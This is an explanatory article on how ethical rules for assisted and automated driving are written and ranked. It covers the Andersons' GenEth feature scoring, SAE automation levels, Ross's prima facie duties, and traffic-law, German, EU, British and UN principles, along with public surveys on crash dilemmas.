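# Ethical rules for assisted and automated driving: how they are written, ranked and extended

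## What an assisted-driving rule is and the decision it governs

An assisted-driving rule specifies when a car's software should steer, brake or refrain from intervening while a person is at the wheel. Examples include "stay in lane", "keep to the speed limit" and "do not hit anyone". These rules raise ethical questions because following one can mean breaking another, and because the driver sometimes has a good reason for driving in a way that the sensors register as an error.

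In *GenEth* (2014), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson reduced the ethical difficulty of assisted driving to a single dilemma. When a driver is speeding, drifting out of lane, or about to hit something, the car can take control or leave the driver alone. Their program, also called GenEth, derives general principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

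Whether the car should take over from the driver depends on the details. If the driver pulls into a clear lane to get round an object, the car should leave the driver alone. If the driver keeps wandering in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, it should take over. It should also take over from a driver who is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason, but not from one who is speeding a passenger to hospital, with a hospital set as the navigation destination. If there is a person in front of the car, no room to change lanes, and the driver has not begun to brake, the car should step in before it is too late.

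To compare the two options the Andersons score each of them on five features, a feature being an ethically relevant aspect of an action:

- prevention of collision
- staying in lane
- respect for the driver's autonomy
- keeping within the speed limit
- prevention of imminent harm to persons

A positive whole number means that the action has the feature to some degree, a negative one means that it lacks the feature, and zero means that the feature plays no part. Unlike the other features, the third, autonomy, is scored the same way in all six of the Andersons' cases. Taking control scores −1 and leaving the driver alone scores +1, whether the driver is swerving sensibly or failing to notice a pedestrian. Autonomy therefore always counts against intervening by the same amount, and any justification for intervening has to come from the other four features.

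### Who is driving

The dilemma presupposes a human driver whom the car could overrule, and not every automated car has one. Driver assistance, in the broad sense, covers systems that steer, brake or limit speed while a human remains the driver. Automated driving covers systems that do the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, and PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart for the public, describes them by who is driving. The table takes its level names from the standard and its examples from the chart.

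| Level | Name | Who is driving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human | Automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human, who supervises constantly | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The human, who supervises constantly | Both of these at the same time |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, until it asks the human to drive | Traffic jam chauffeur |
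| 4 | High driving automation | The system, under limited conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, everywhere and in all conditions | As Level 4, without the limits |

(The standard uses "driver assistance" as the name of Level 1 alone, which is narrower than the sense above.)

A level describes the feature that is switched on, so one car can move between levels during a trip. It also describes the role the design gives the human, regardless of how well the human performs it. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, but is neglecting the job.

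The Andersons' take-over fits this scale badly. SAE excludes emergency braking and lane keeping assistance from its definition of driving automation because they intervene only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. Braking for the unseen pedestrian is a momentary intervention of this kind. Taking the wheel from someone who has been weaving for a mile looks more like automated driving that the driver did not request. In 2014 the Andersons thought the technology for this was just beyond what existed. Engineers have since worked on it directly. *Designing a Guardian Angel*, by Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, describes a function in an automated vehicle that overrides a person who is driving manually when it detects an imminent accident and finds a way to avoid it.

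Better automation has removed part of the problem at the top of the scale. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) treats the Waymo robotaxis as Level 4. A Level 4 taxi has no driver to overrule, so the autonomy feature no longer applies, or covers only a passenger's wishes, while the other four features remain. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

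Cars that people buy are, if anything, moving away from Level 3 automation. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with two of its models. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Liability also matters, since the manufacturer bears it from Level 3 upwards. Carmakers are instead selling hands-free Level 2 systems, which leave the driver responsible. Many cars will therefore have both capable software and a human in charge, which is the situation the dilemma describes.

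### From a rule to a movement of the car

A real system has more than two options. It can sound a warning, stiffen the steering, brake gently or brake hard, and it can follow any of a large number of paths. Planning software of the conventional kind runs in a fast loop. From the sensor data it estimates where everything is, and it predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. It then generates a batch of candidate paths, each a line along the road with a speed at every point, and throws out those that the car could not physically follow or that run into something. It scores the rest on such things as comfort, progress, distance from other cars and position in the lane. The car follows the best path for a fraction of a second, and the loop starts again. (Some newer systems replace much of this with a neural network trained on recorded driving, and then there may be no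 list of scores to inspect.)

A rule can enter this loop as a filter that removes candidate actions or as a penalty in the score. Anderson and Anderson propose a third way. Their principle takes any two actions and returns the ethically preferable one. The software uses these comparisons to sort all the possible actions, and the car takes the one ranked first. Choosing between taking over and leaving the driver alone then means sorting a list of two. This method needs the preference to be transitive, meaning that if braking is preferable to swerving and swerving is preferable to doing nothing, braking must also be preferable to doing nothing. Without transitivity, there may be no action that ranks above all the others.

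On this view the rule applies all the time, not only when a crash threatens. In *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), Susan Anderson argues that a machine dealing with people never has to work out whether a situation raises an ethical question, because there are always better and worse things to do and the principle should cover all of them, however trivial. That seems right for driving, where most ethical choices concern following distances and approach speeds. It also means that a lot depends on the scores, which the principle takes as given. In the Andersons' design, other components handle questions of time and probability, such as how likely it is that the shape ahead is a person, and they have to supply the scores before any comparison can start.

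### Domain rules, prima facie duties and moral theories

"Stay in lane" is a domain-specific rule, or domain rule, which applies to one kind of activity and uses that activity's terms. It doesn't apply to a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the same program, describes how the program arrived at duties about harm, benefit and the patient's autonomy for that robot. Domain rules appeal to engineers because software can measure a car's position in its lane many times a second, while nobody knows how to measure human welfare from a windscreen camera.

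Most domain rules for driving have exceptions, and the idea of a prima facie duty helps explain how a rule can have exceptions and still be a rule. A prima facie duty is one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. The term comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He ought to prevent the accident, but the promise still counts, even though a weightier duty overrides it. Ross apologised for the Latin because it suggests a mere first impression, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation that bears on what one ought to do.

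Ross's list of such duties includes keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, doing good and not injuring others, and he thought the duty not to injure others was more stringent than the duty to do good. He denied that any formula could settle conflicts between duties. Instead, he thought one has to study the situation and form an opinion, which is never certain. The Andersons adopt his picture of many duties, none of them absolute, but they look for a principle to settle conflicts because a machine cannot wait for a considered opinion to form. In their 2009 article, *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they call the problem of finding one the "decision principle problem", and GenEth is their attempt to solve it. If Ross was right that no such principle exists, the most they can hope for is one that matches good judgement over a limited range of cases, which might be enough for a car.

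A moral theory is more ambitious than either of these. It is a general account of what makes actions right, from which particular duties should follow. Three families come up again and again in writing on machine ethics:

- Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results alone, and the best-known of them, utilitarianism, requires whatever produces the most happiness overall.
- Kantian theories, as Pianalto (2023), in *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties*, summarises them, require us always to treat people with respect and never to harm them as a means to good ends.
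- Contractualist theories count an action as wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together.

Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, recall that their first program computed the right action according to hedonistic act utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and displeasure. This was feasible, but they objected to the theory on moral grounds because it can justify sacrificing one person for a greater total and ignores what people deserve for their past actions. They thought Kant's approach, by contrast, could be criticized for ignoring consequences. A set of prima facie duties could include both kinds of consideration. The set could also differ between domains, and duties could be added or removed as the need became clear.

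The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) presents Ross's view as a theory in its own right, a rival to both Kant's and the utilitarians'. Ross rejected monism, the view that every obligation derives from one ultimate principle. But someone can reject monism and still hold a general view about which duties are basic and which derive from others, so calling this approach "ethics without a theory" would be a little misleading.

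### Rules that protect and rules that matter in themselves

In driving, for example, staying in lane matters mainly because it helps prevent crashes. A car that holds its lane is predictable, so other people can overtake it, follow it or cross behind it without guessing what it will do. Touching a lane marking does not in itself wrong anyone. Preventing harm to people, by contrast, is worth doing for its own sake.

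Ross's distinction between basic duties and duties derived from them, set out in the essay *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, helps put this more exactly. The duty to obey the law, for instance, rests on gratitude for what the state provides, an implicit promise made by living there, and the good that laws do. The duty weakens if one of these grounds is missing, as when a very bad government does no good. If all of its grounds are missing, a derived duty may disappear entirely. In the card game Cheat, where everyone has agreed to lie, a lie is not even slightly wrong. But some derived duties never lapse. Paying a debt always keeps a promise, so there is always a reason to pay.

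There is usually a reason to keep to the lane, as there is to tell the truth, but sometimes there is no such reason, or there is a reason to leave the lane, such as a fallen tree in it. Braking for a pedestrian always prevents harm, so there is always a reason to do it, as there is to pay a debt.

GenEth's scores do not record any of this. Lane keeping and harm prevention stand side by side as two of five numbers, with nothing to show that one draws its importance from the other. The weaving driver shows why that matters. With nothing ahead, both options score the same on collision, and both score zero on harm. Only lane keeping favours taking over, and it is enough to defeat the driver's autonomy. The verdict may well be correct, since weaving is often a sign of a drunk or sleepy driver and a crash could be a minute away. But this defence appeals to harm, and according to the scores no harm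 is in question. Either the lane score is quietly standing in for a risk that nobody entered, or the car is overruling a person for the sake of the paint. (The law adds something to the lane's side even on an empty road, though by Ross's account the duty to obey it is derived too.)

A planner that adds up penalties has a related problem. If drifting out of lane is bad because it risks a collision, a score with separate penalties for drifting and collision counts the same danger twice.

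The protective rules are still worth keeping alongside "prevent harm". The software has to predict imminent harm, and by the time it can do so with confidence, there may be half a second left. Because it can measure lane position, it can apply a lane rule early, when a small correction is enough. Other road users can also rely on that rule without knowing the car's predictions. The speed limit works in much the same way. Respect for the driver's autonomy is harder to classify because it seems to belong in both groups. People have a claim to run their own affairs, and the driver sometimes has information that the car lacks, such as how ill a passenger is.

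### What a rule-writer has to settle

Anyone who writes or judges rules like these has to ask where the rules come from and how to make them work together. Traffic law supplies rules on lanes and speed limits more or less ready-made, but it doesn't establish how much weight to give a driver's autonomy. Ethicists, official bodies or the public might decide that. Making several rules work together includes deciding when one yields to another and whether the driver or the car has the final say.

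The third question is whether any of this requires a single underlying moral theory. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson concedes that a utilitarian might combine every feature into one, net good. He prefers a longer list because it shows the reasoning behind a decision. A utilitarian could accept the longer list for that reason, as a convenient record, and still insist that net good determines how much each feature weighs.

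## Where driving rules come from: traffic law, official principles and public opinion

Traffic law already contains most of the rules that a car needs. In the United States each state has its own traffic code, but all the states take principles, and much of their wording, from a model text called the Uniform Vehicle Code. The 2000 edition is the work of the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Laws and Ordinances, and it binds nobody until a state enacts it. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, find three basic responsibilities in it:

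- Lane keeping (§ 11-309a): drive "as nearly as practicable entirely within a single lane", and leave the lane only after making sure that the move is safe.
- Following distance (§ 11-310a): follow no more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speed, the traffic and the condition of the road.
- Speed (§ 11-801): drive no faster than is reasonable and prudent under the conditions, including hazards that have not appeared yet.

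Section 11-504 also requires every driver to take due care not to hit pedestrians or people on human-powered vehicles such as bicycles. It applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so a driver who has the right of way must still look out for someone stepping off the kerb.

### The exception inside the lane rule

The law requires drivers to stay in lane only as far as is practicable, so a driver who goes round a fallen tree has kept the rule. A deliberate lane change is also lawful if the driver checks first. The Andersons' driver who pulls into a clear lane to get round an object therefore breaks no rule, if she looked before moving. The driver who keeps wandering out of the lane does break the rule, even on an empty road, because she drifts without checking.

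A programmer can represent this in two ways. One is to write the exception into the rule, so that passing the tree counts as compliance. The other is to count every departure from the lane as a breach and let a weightier duty override it, which is closer to Ross's view and to GenEth. The car goes round the tree either way, but the two approaches differ in smaller cases, such as moving half a metre over the line to give a cyclist more room. If that is a breach, it needs a fairly weighty justification, and the car will log many "violations" that a traffic court might not recognise.

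Some traffic rules are much less flexible. Several states set absolute speed limits, and D'Amato and colleagues find nothing in the traffic code itself that justifies exceeding them, even though people routinely do. The Andersons' driver who is speeding a passenger to hospital would have to rely instead on the legal doctrine of necessity, which excuses some breaches that prevent a worse harm.

Some traffic laws are too vague for a planner to apply directly. It cannot follow at a "reasonable and prudent" distance until a programmer turns that phrase into a number. A two-second gap, for example, is 60 metres at 108 km/h, which may be too short on a wet road. D'Amato and colleagues think courts should judge such programming choices by the standard of reasonableness that applies to human drivers. Where the code is clear, they want automated cars to comply strictly, partly because legislators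 could then change how the cars drive by changing the code, which has never worked so directly with human drivers.

The code does not appeal to any moral theory. D'Amato and colleagues offer something like one by treating traffic law, together with the court decisions around it, as a social contract for driving. They think this contract adequately defines a car's ethical and legal responsibilities, and they draw from it a short hierarchy of rules headed by the duty of care. They cite the legal scholar Henry Prakken, who studied Dutch traffic law and argued that ethical and legal requirements almost completely coincide, since both embody the values of safety and efficiency. That is plausible for rules about lanes and following distances. It helps less with driver assistance, because all four of the duties above fall on the driver, and none of them specifies when a car may take control from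 the driver.

### Germany's twenty rules

The German transport minister set up a commission in 2016 to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court chaired it, and its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop, the president of the country's largest motoring club, the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains twenty rules, which have no legal force of their own.

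The rules do not mention lane keeping. The closest is Rule 5, which requires cars to drive defensively, anticipate trouble and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, so that dilemmas do not arise. Rule 2 allows automated driving to be licensed only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Other rules deal with liability, data, hacking and driver training.

The commission is more exact about harm. Its Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commissioners point out that damaging a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and that other property damage could bring down a city's power grid. They adopted the rule anyway, knowing that it will sometimes give the wrong answer, because engineers can implement it and it should reduce injuries in most cases.

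Rule 9 caused the most trouble. It forbids distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex or physical or mental constitution, and it forbids offsetting one victim against another. Yet it also allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission argues that nobody knows, when the software is written, who will be in the way of the car. If the programming lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest at that point, including the people whom a car later hits. The commissioners compare it to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand although it will harm a few.

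The commission's members refuse to conclude from this that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They follow a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to mere instruments. This reasoning is Kantian, while the argument from prior interest is closer to contractualism. The two may conflict, since a policy of saving the greater number might also lower everyone's risk in advance. However, the condition that risk must fall equally for everyone would exclude a policy of swerving onto pavements, which would raise the risk for people who mostly walk and lower it for people who mostly drive. The last sentence of Rule 9 also excludes that policy, because it says that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved in it. When several people are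 already in danger and the car can save only some of them, the commission thought it might be reasonable to save as many as possible, but its members could not agree and asked for more research.

The Ethics Commission's report also discusses the driver's autonomy more fully than any other official text considered here. In the commission's view, autonomy includes the freedom to make objectively unreasonable choices, such as driving aggressively or exceeding an advisory speed limit, and "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". An assistance system that warns a tired driver is acceptable, but a car that refuses to start until the driver has taken a break is much more doubtful. The commissioners liken such a car to a care robot that forces patients to take their medicine. The comparison is weak because a patient who refuses medicine mostly risks her own health, whereas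 a driver who falls asleep may kill someone else. The commission's own Rule 2 also puts the protection of individuals first.

In August 2017, Germany's federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird. Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving then made some of the rules law. It requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Act omits the ban on offsetting victims, which had divided the commission. A 2022 decree added that a car may not put the safety of other people below that of its occupants. The decree responded to a Mercedes representative's remark that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

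### European recommendations and European law

Three years after the German report, fourteen independent experts advised the European Commission. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), made twenty recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers. The recommendations are only advice, and the Commission takes no responsibility for the views in them. The first six concern road safety, risk and dilemmas, and the rest deal with data, algorithms and responsibility.

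Recommendation 4 applies directly to the lane rule, because it treats traffic rules as a means to road safety and not as an end in themselves. The experts want a careful study of when to change a rule, when to let an automated vehicle break it, and when the vehicle should hand over control so that a human can decide whether to break it. D'Amato and colleagues, by contrast, would have the car follow the traffic code wherever the code is clear and would look to the wider law for exceptions. Both positions may lead to the same behaviour at a fallen tree, but the European group expects regulators to review the rules with automated vehicles in mind.

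The group also approached dilemmas differently from the German commission. It doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, and proposed instead to judge how the car distributes risk all the time. When a car passes a cyclist with a lorry coming the other way, each extra ten centimetres it leaves for the cyclist shifts a little risk towards its own passengers and the lorry. Thousands of such choices determine who tends to get hurt, and the group would consider the outcome of a rare crash ethical if it followed from a fair pattern of these choices. Recommendation 5 adds that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as everyone else.

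Bonnefon and colleagues base their recommendations on the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and they appeal to principles such as justice, dignity and non-maleficence (not doing harm). These principles are more like Ross's list of duties than a moral theory, because the recommendations don't derive them from a more basic principle.

Later EU law is shorter and more direct. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a fixed area or cars that park themselves. In the original text, the driving system must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates and give the highest priority to protecting human life. When some risk to life is unavoidable, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics, and it may not give people outside the vehicle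 lower priority than those inside. The last two requirements closely match the German law of 2021 and 2022. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March this year.

A regulation like this takes its lane rule entirely from national law. The EU does not define staying in lane itself, so an approval authority in Spain will test against Spanish lane rules and their exceptions.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

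In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, framed so that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the country's roads safer overall. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June, with responses due by 9 September 2026, according to the National Law Review.

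The draft contains ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
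10. take account of the territory where they operate

Lane keeping comes under the first of these, through the law on road markings, and arguably under the fifth. Harm to people comes under several. Under Principle 6, for example, vehicles should minimise risk to both occupants and others, without disproportionately increasing it for any group of road users. The principles are not ranked, although they can conflict. A car that mounts the pavement to avoid a lorry seems to serve Principle 3 at the expense of Principle 1. The lack of ranking may be tolerable, because the principles are meant to guide a minister's decision about a vehicle and no car will run them as code, but an engineer would still have to rank them.

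The "careful and competent" standard is also less definite than it sounds. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered two alternatives, which were to be as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents to their consultation agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. Industry respondents said last year that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The Department for Transport argues that the standard is already higher than the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or careless.

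The department decided to describe good driving by behaviour rather than set a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions. British trials will be too small to show statistically whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise it. Larger fleets do produce figures, and the department cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States. The approval decision therefore depends largely on conduct, but the draft contains no moral theory or other account of what makes conduct good. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar test for automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

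### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum is a UN body in which governments negotiate vehicle standards. It produced two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and the UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement. The trade database GlobalAutoRegs lists the first as No. 26 and the second as No. 185.

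The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The same news story, carried by Global Issues (2026), said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal process for the UN Regulation takes longer. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the UN Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation depends on each country's legislative process, as the US road safety regulator explained in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country may also decide that it cannot adopt the text and tell the forum why.

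Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, quotes the draft's main requirements on harm. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The draft thus forbids causing a collision but only requires the system to aim to reduce the severity of one it can't avoid. Ross likewise thought the duty not to injure was stricter than the duty to do good. GenEth's features, prevention of collision and prevention of imminent harm, do not distinguish between harm the car would cause and harm it would fail to prevent.

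The draft contains no numerical limits for driving performance. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Japan's representative explained at the forum's March meeting that the texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China is writing more detailed provisions into its own national rules.

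Like the British draft, the UN Regulation measures the car against a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that treats this phrase as a general concept, requires manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any one method is better than the others. One manufacturer could compare its car with a mathematical model of a good driver's reactions, while another could check its car against a list of a good driver's behaviours. Two cars could therefore meet the same standard but respond differently to a drifting lane change.

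The table compares the six legal and official texts.

| Text | Authors and force | Lane keeping | Harm to people | Moral theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Vehicle Code | National committee; binding where states enact its wording | A detailed rule with an exception | Due care towards pedestrians and cyclists | None |
| German rules, 2017 | Commission set up by a minister; advisory, partly law since 2021 | No rule | Life before property; no sorting of victims by personal features | Kantian dignity, with a contractualist argument |
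| EU recommendations, 2020 | Independent experts; advisory | No rule, but a call to study exceptions to traffic rules | Fair distribution of risk | Several principles from EU treaties and rights |
| EU regulation, 2022 | European Commission; binding | National traffic rules apply | Life has highest priority; outsiders rank no lower than occupants | None |
| British draft, 2026 | Transport ministry, under a 2024 Act; to guide authorisation | Traffic law and Highway Code apply | Least risk to all, with no group bearing a disproportionate increase | None |
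| UN rules, 2026 | Governments; effect depends on treaty and national procedures | Traffic rules apply | Cause no collisions; reduce the severity of unavoidable ones | None |

The official principles are mainly about harm. None of them covers how a car should keep its lane, which is left to traffic law. The texts with legal force address harm without adopting a moral theory. Their drafters may hold different theories and still agree that a car should not choose its victims by age.

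### What members of the public prefer

In a 2019 study in *Risk Analysis*, Björn Meder and colleagues asked members of the public what a car should do when a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of it. The car could brake and stay in its lane, at the risk of hitting the pedestrian, or brake and swerve, at the risk of hitting a bystander on the pavement. According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve*, the researchers recruited 872 participants for the first experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. The chance of hitting the bystander was 50% for some participants, while others learned that the car could not estimate it.

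More than 85% preferred the car to stay in its lane when the bystander's risk was known, and about 70% did when it was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when staying was also safer, with the pedestrian's risk at 20% and the bystander's at 50%. When both risks were 50%, people still found staying more acceptable.

The 80% case is the best test of the lane rule, because swerving there gives the lower chance of a collision. Fewer than 15% of participants swerved overall. If the three levels of risk had equal numbers of participants, fewer than 45% of those in the 80% case swerved, even if everyone who swerved was in that group. A majority would therefore have stayed in lane even where that made a collision more likely.

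People may want the car to stay in its lane without valuing lane keeping in itself. In this story, swerving means driving at someone on a pavement who had no part in the emergency, and many participants may have objected to that. Rule 9 of the German commission would support their objection. Other people also expect a car to stay in its lane, and a car that does so is easier to control. An experiment with an empty lane to swerve into would separate these explanations better, though hardly anyone would then want the car to stay in its lane.

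In the second experiment, 766 participants judged the car's manoeuvre after the event. Whether the car had hit anyone made no difference to their opinion of staying in the lane, but it greatly affected their opinion of swerving. About 40% preferred swerving when it had ended without a collision, and fewer than 20% when it had ended with one. The car has the same information in both cases when it decides, so a rule-writer cannot follow both opinions. Judging by these results, a company whose car swerves and hits someone will probably face more blame and anger than one whose car brakes in its lane and hits someone.

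The Moral Machine, a far larger online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018, asked more than two million people which of two crashes a car should choose. The potential victims differed in number and included children, old people, doctors and homeless people. Most people wanted the car to save the larger group, but American respondents also tended to prefer letting old people, obese people and people with criminal records die. D'Amato and colleagues take this as a sign that prejudice easily enters crowdsourced ethics.

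They also make the practical objection that a car cannot recognise a doctor or a convict, and cannot reliably predict how a collision several seconds away will turn out. Even a car with both abilities might behave perversely if it simply minimised harm. In an example by the philosopher Patrick Lin, it would aim for a cyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet improves the odds of survival. This objection is to harm minimisation as a policy, so it would hold even if every survey participant were free of prejudice.

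The Moral Machine is defensible as a description of public attitudes. Legislators can use it to see which rules the public will find hard to accept. They might act on the preference for saving more people and ignore the preference for sparing fit people over obese people, but the survey cannot justify that choice. For that, they need a principle such as equal respect for persons.

People's opinions also depend on whether they are thinking as citizens or as buyers. In a 2016 study by Bonnefon, who later chaired the European expert group, and two colleagues, participants thinking as citizens preferred cars that would sacrifice their passengers to minimise deaths, but as buyers they wanted their own cars to protect the people inside. European law is in line with the preference they expressed as citizens.

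### Who should decide

D'Amato and colleagues would leave the matter to legislators and courts. They argue that traffic law has already been developed through many rounds of legislation and litigation, and that developers need to translate it into engineering requirements, without new laws or "endless philosophical debate". An argument from human rights also supports giving the decision to the state, but not the claim that existing law is enough. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take precautions against lethal dangers, so a state that let each manufacturer choose whom its cars protect would be neglecting a duty. This approach is weak when legislators decline to decide, as Germany's parliament did on offsetting victims, because someone still has to write software that either offsets victims or does not.

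Ethicists can notice what legislators and survey participants miss, such as contradictory verdicts on similar cases. The Andersons rely on this skill when they derive a principle from ethicists' verdicts. But ethicists are not elected, and they disagree with one another. The German commission, which included carmakers as well as philosophers, stated its disagreement openly. Its rules gained authority when parliament adopted some of them.

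The argument for consulting the public is that everyone has to share the road with these cars, including people who will never buy one. Surveys of crash dilemmas are one way to do this, and workshops are another. The British transport department ran six workshops in three places on what careful and competent driving means. Participants found the phrase ambiguous and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it meant better than average. They described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. These answers are much more useful to an engineer than a ranking of who should die. The European experts wanted public deliberation to continue as the technology develops.

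The dispute is easier to handle one rule at a time. A lane rule works because everybody follows the same one, so a single public authority is best placed to set it, even if several versions would have worked equally well. A ban on choosing victims by age or weight protects people whom a majority might be willing to sacrifice, so a poll is a poor way to decide it. How much space a car should leave for a cyclist seems a good subject for public discussion that includes cyclists.

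The driver's autonomy remains the hardest item to assign. Apart from the German report, the recent official texts are mainly about vehicles that drive themselves, and they tend to avoid conflicts between car and driver. The British draft leaves it to other parts of the regulatory system to cover how control returns to a human. The original EU regulation lets a dual-mode vehicle switch between manual and automated driving only when it is standing still. Somebody writing an assisted-driving rule therefore has the German report's warning against too much safety, but no numerical weight for a driver's wish to be left alone.

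## Deriving a driving principle from ethicists' verdicts

An ethicist using the program GenEth takes one situation at a time, decides which of two actions is better and scores what is at stake. The ethicist doesn't have to say how much weight a driver's wish to be left alone should carry in general. The principle that GenEth derives from these verdicts agrees with all of them and also applies to situations that nobody has judged.

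### Why ethicists, and only where they agree

Anderson and Anderson reject the view that right and wrong are relative to a society or a person. They hold that ethicists agree on which features matter and what to do in many particular cases. They expect even more agreement about machines, because people agree more easily on how a machine should treat them than on how they should treat one another. They think a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

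In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they add that humans evolved to favour themselves and their own group. A machine that learns from ethicists' clear cases would not have that bias, so it might behave better than most people. They also complain that critics of machine ethics tend to assume every dilemma is a matter of life or death, and therefore contentious. Their complaint mostly holds for driving, since hardly anyone would defend wandering across the lanes of an empty road.

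The restriction to agreed cases is easier to follow in driver assistance than in automated driving. If ethicists can't agree on whether a car should take over, the car can leave the driver in control. A driverless taxi has no driver to defer to, so when two people step out in front of it, anything it does, including braking in a straight line, is one of the disputed options. Even with a driver on board, leaving the driver in control is not quite neutral, because it is one of the two actions the ethicists are judging.

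When two ethicists disagree about the weaving driver, GenEth's format shows why. They may have different features in mind, score the weaving differently, or agree on both and give the driver's autonomy a different weight. A dispute over scores is probably easier to settle than one over weights.

The method predates the program. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe it as a version of John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which one adjusts particular judgements and general principles to fit each other. Their program at the time, MedEthEx, advised on medical dilemmas using verdicts from two published bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist, whose views they described as reflecting a general consensus. In the driving derivation, one ethicist likewise chooses the features and the scores. The consensus is therefore partly an assumption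 about how other ethicists would judge, which the Andersons later tested with five of them.

### Turning a case into numbers

Each feature comes with a duty either to maximise it or to minimise it, and GenEth infers which from the ethicist's verdict. If the feature is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, the program proposes a duty to maximise it. In the opposite case, it proposes a duty to minimise it. The ethicist then confirms or rejects the proposal. All five driving duties are duties to maximise, so an action's score on a duty equals its score on the feature. For a duty to minimise, the two scores would have opposite signs.

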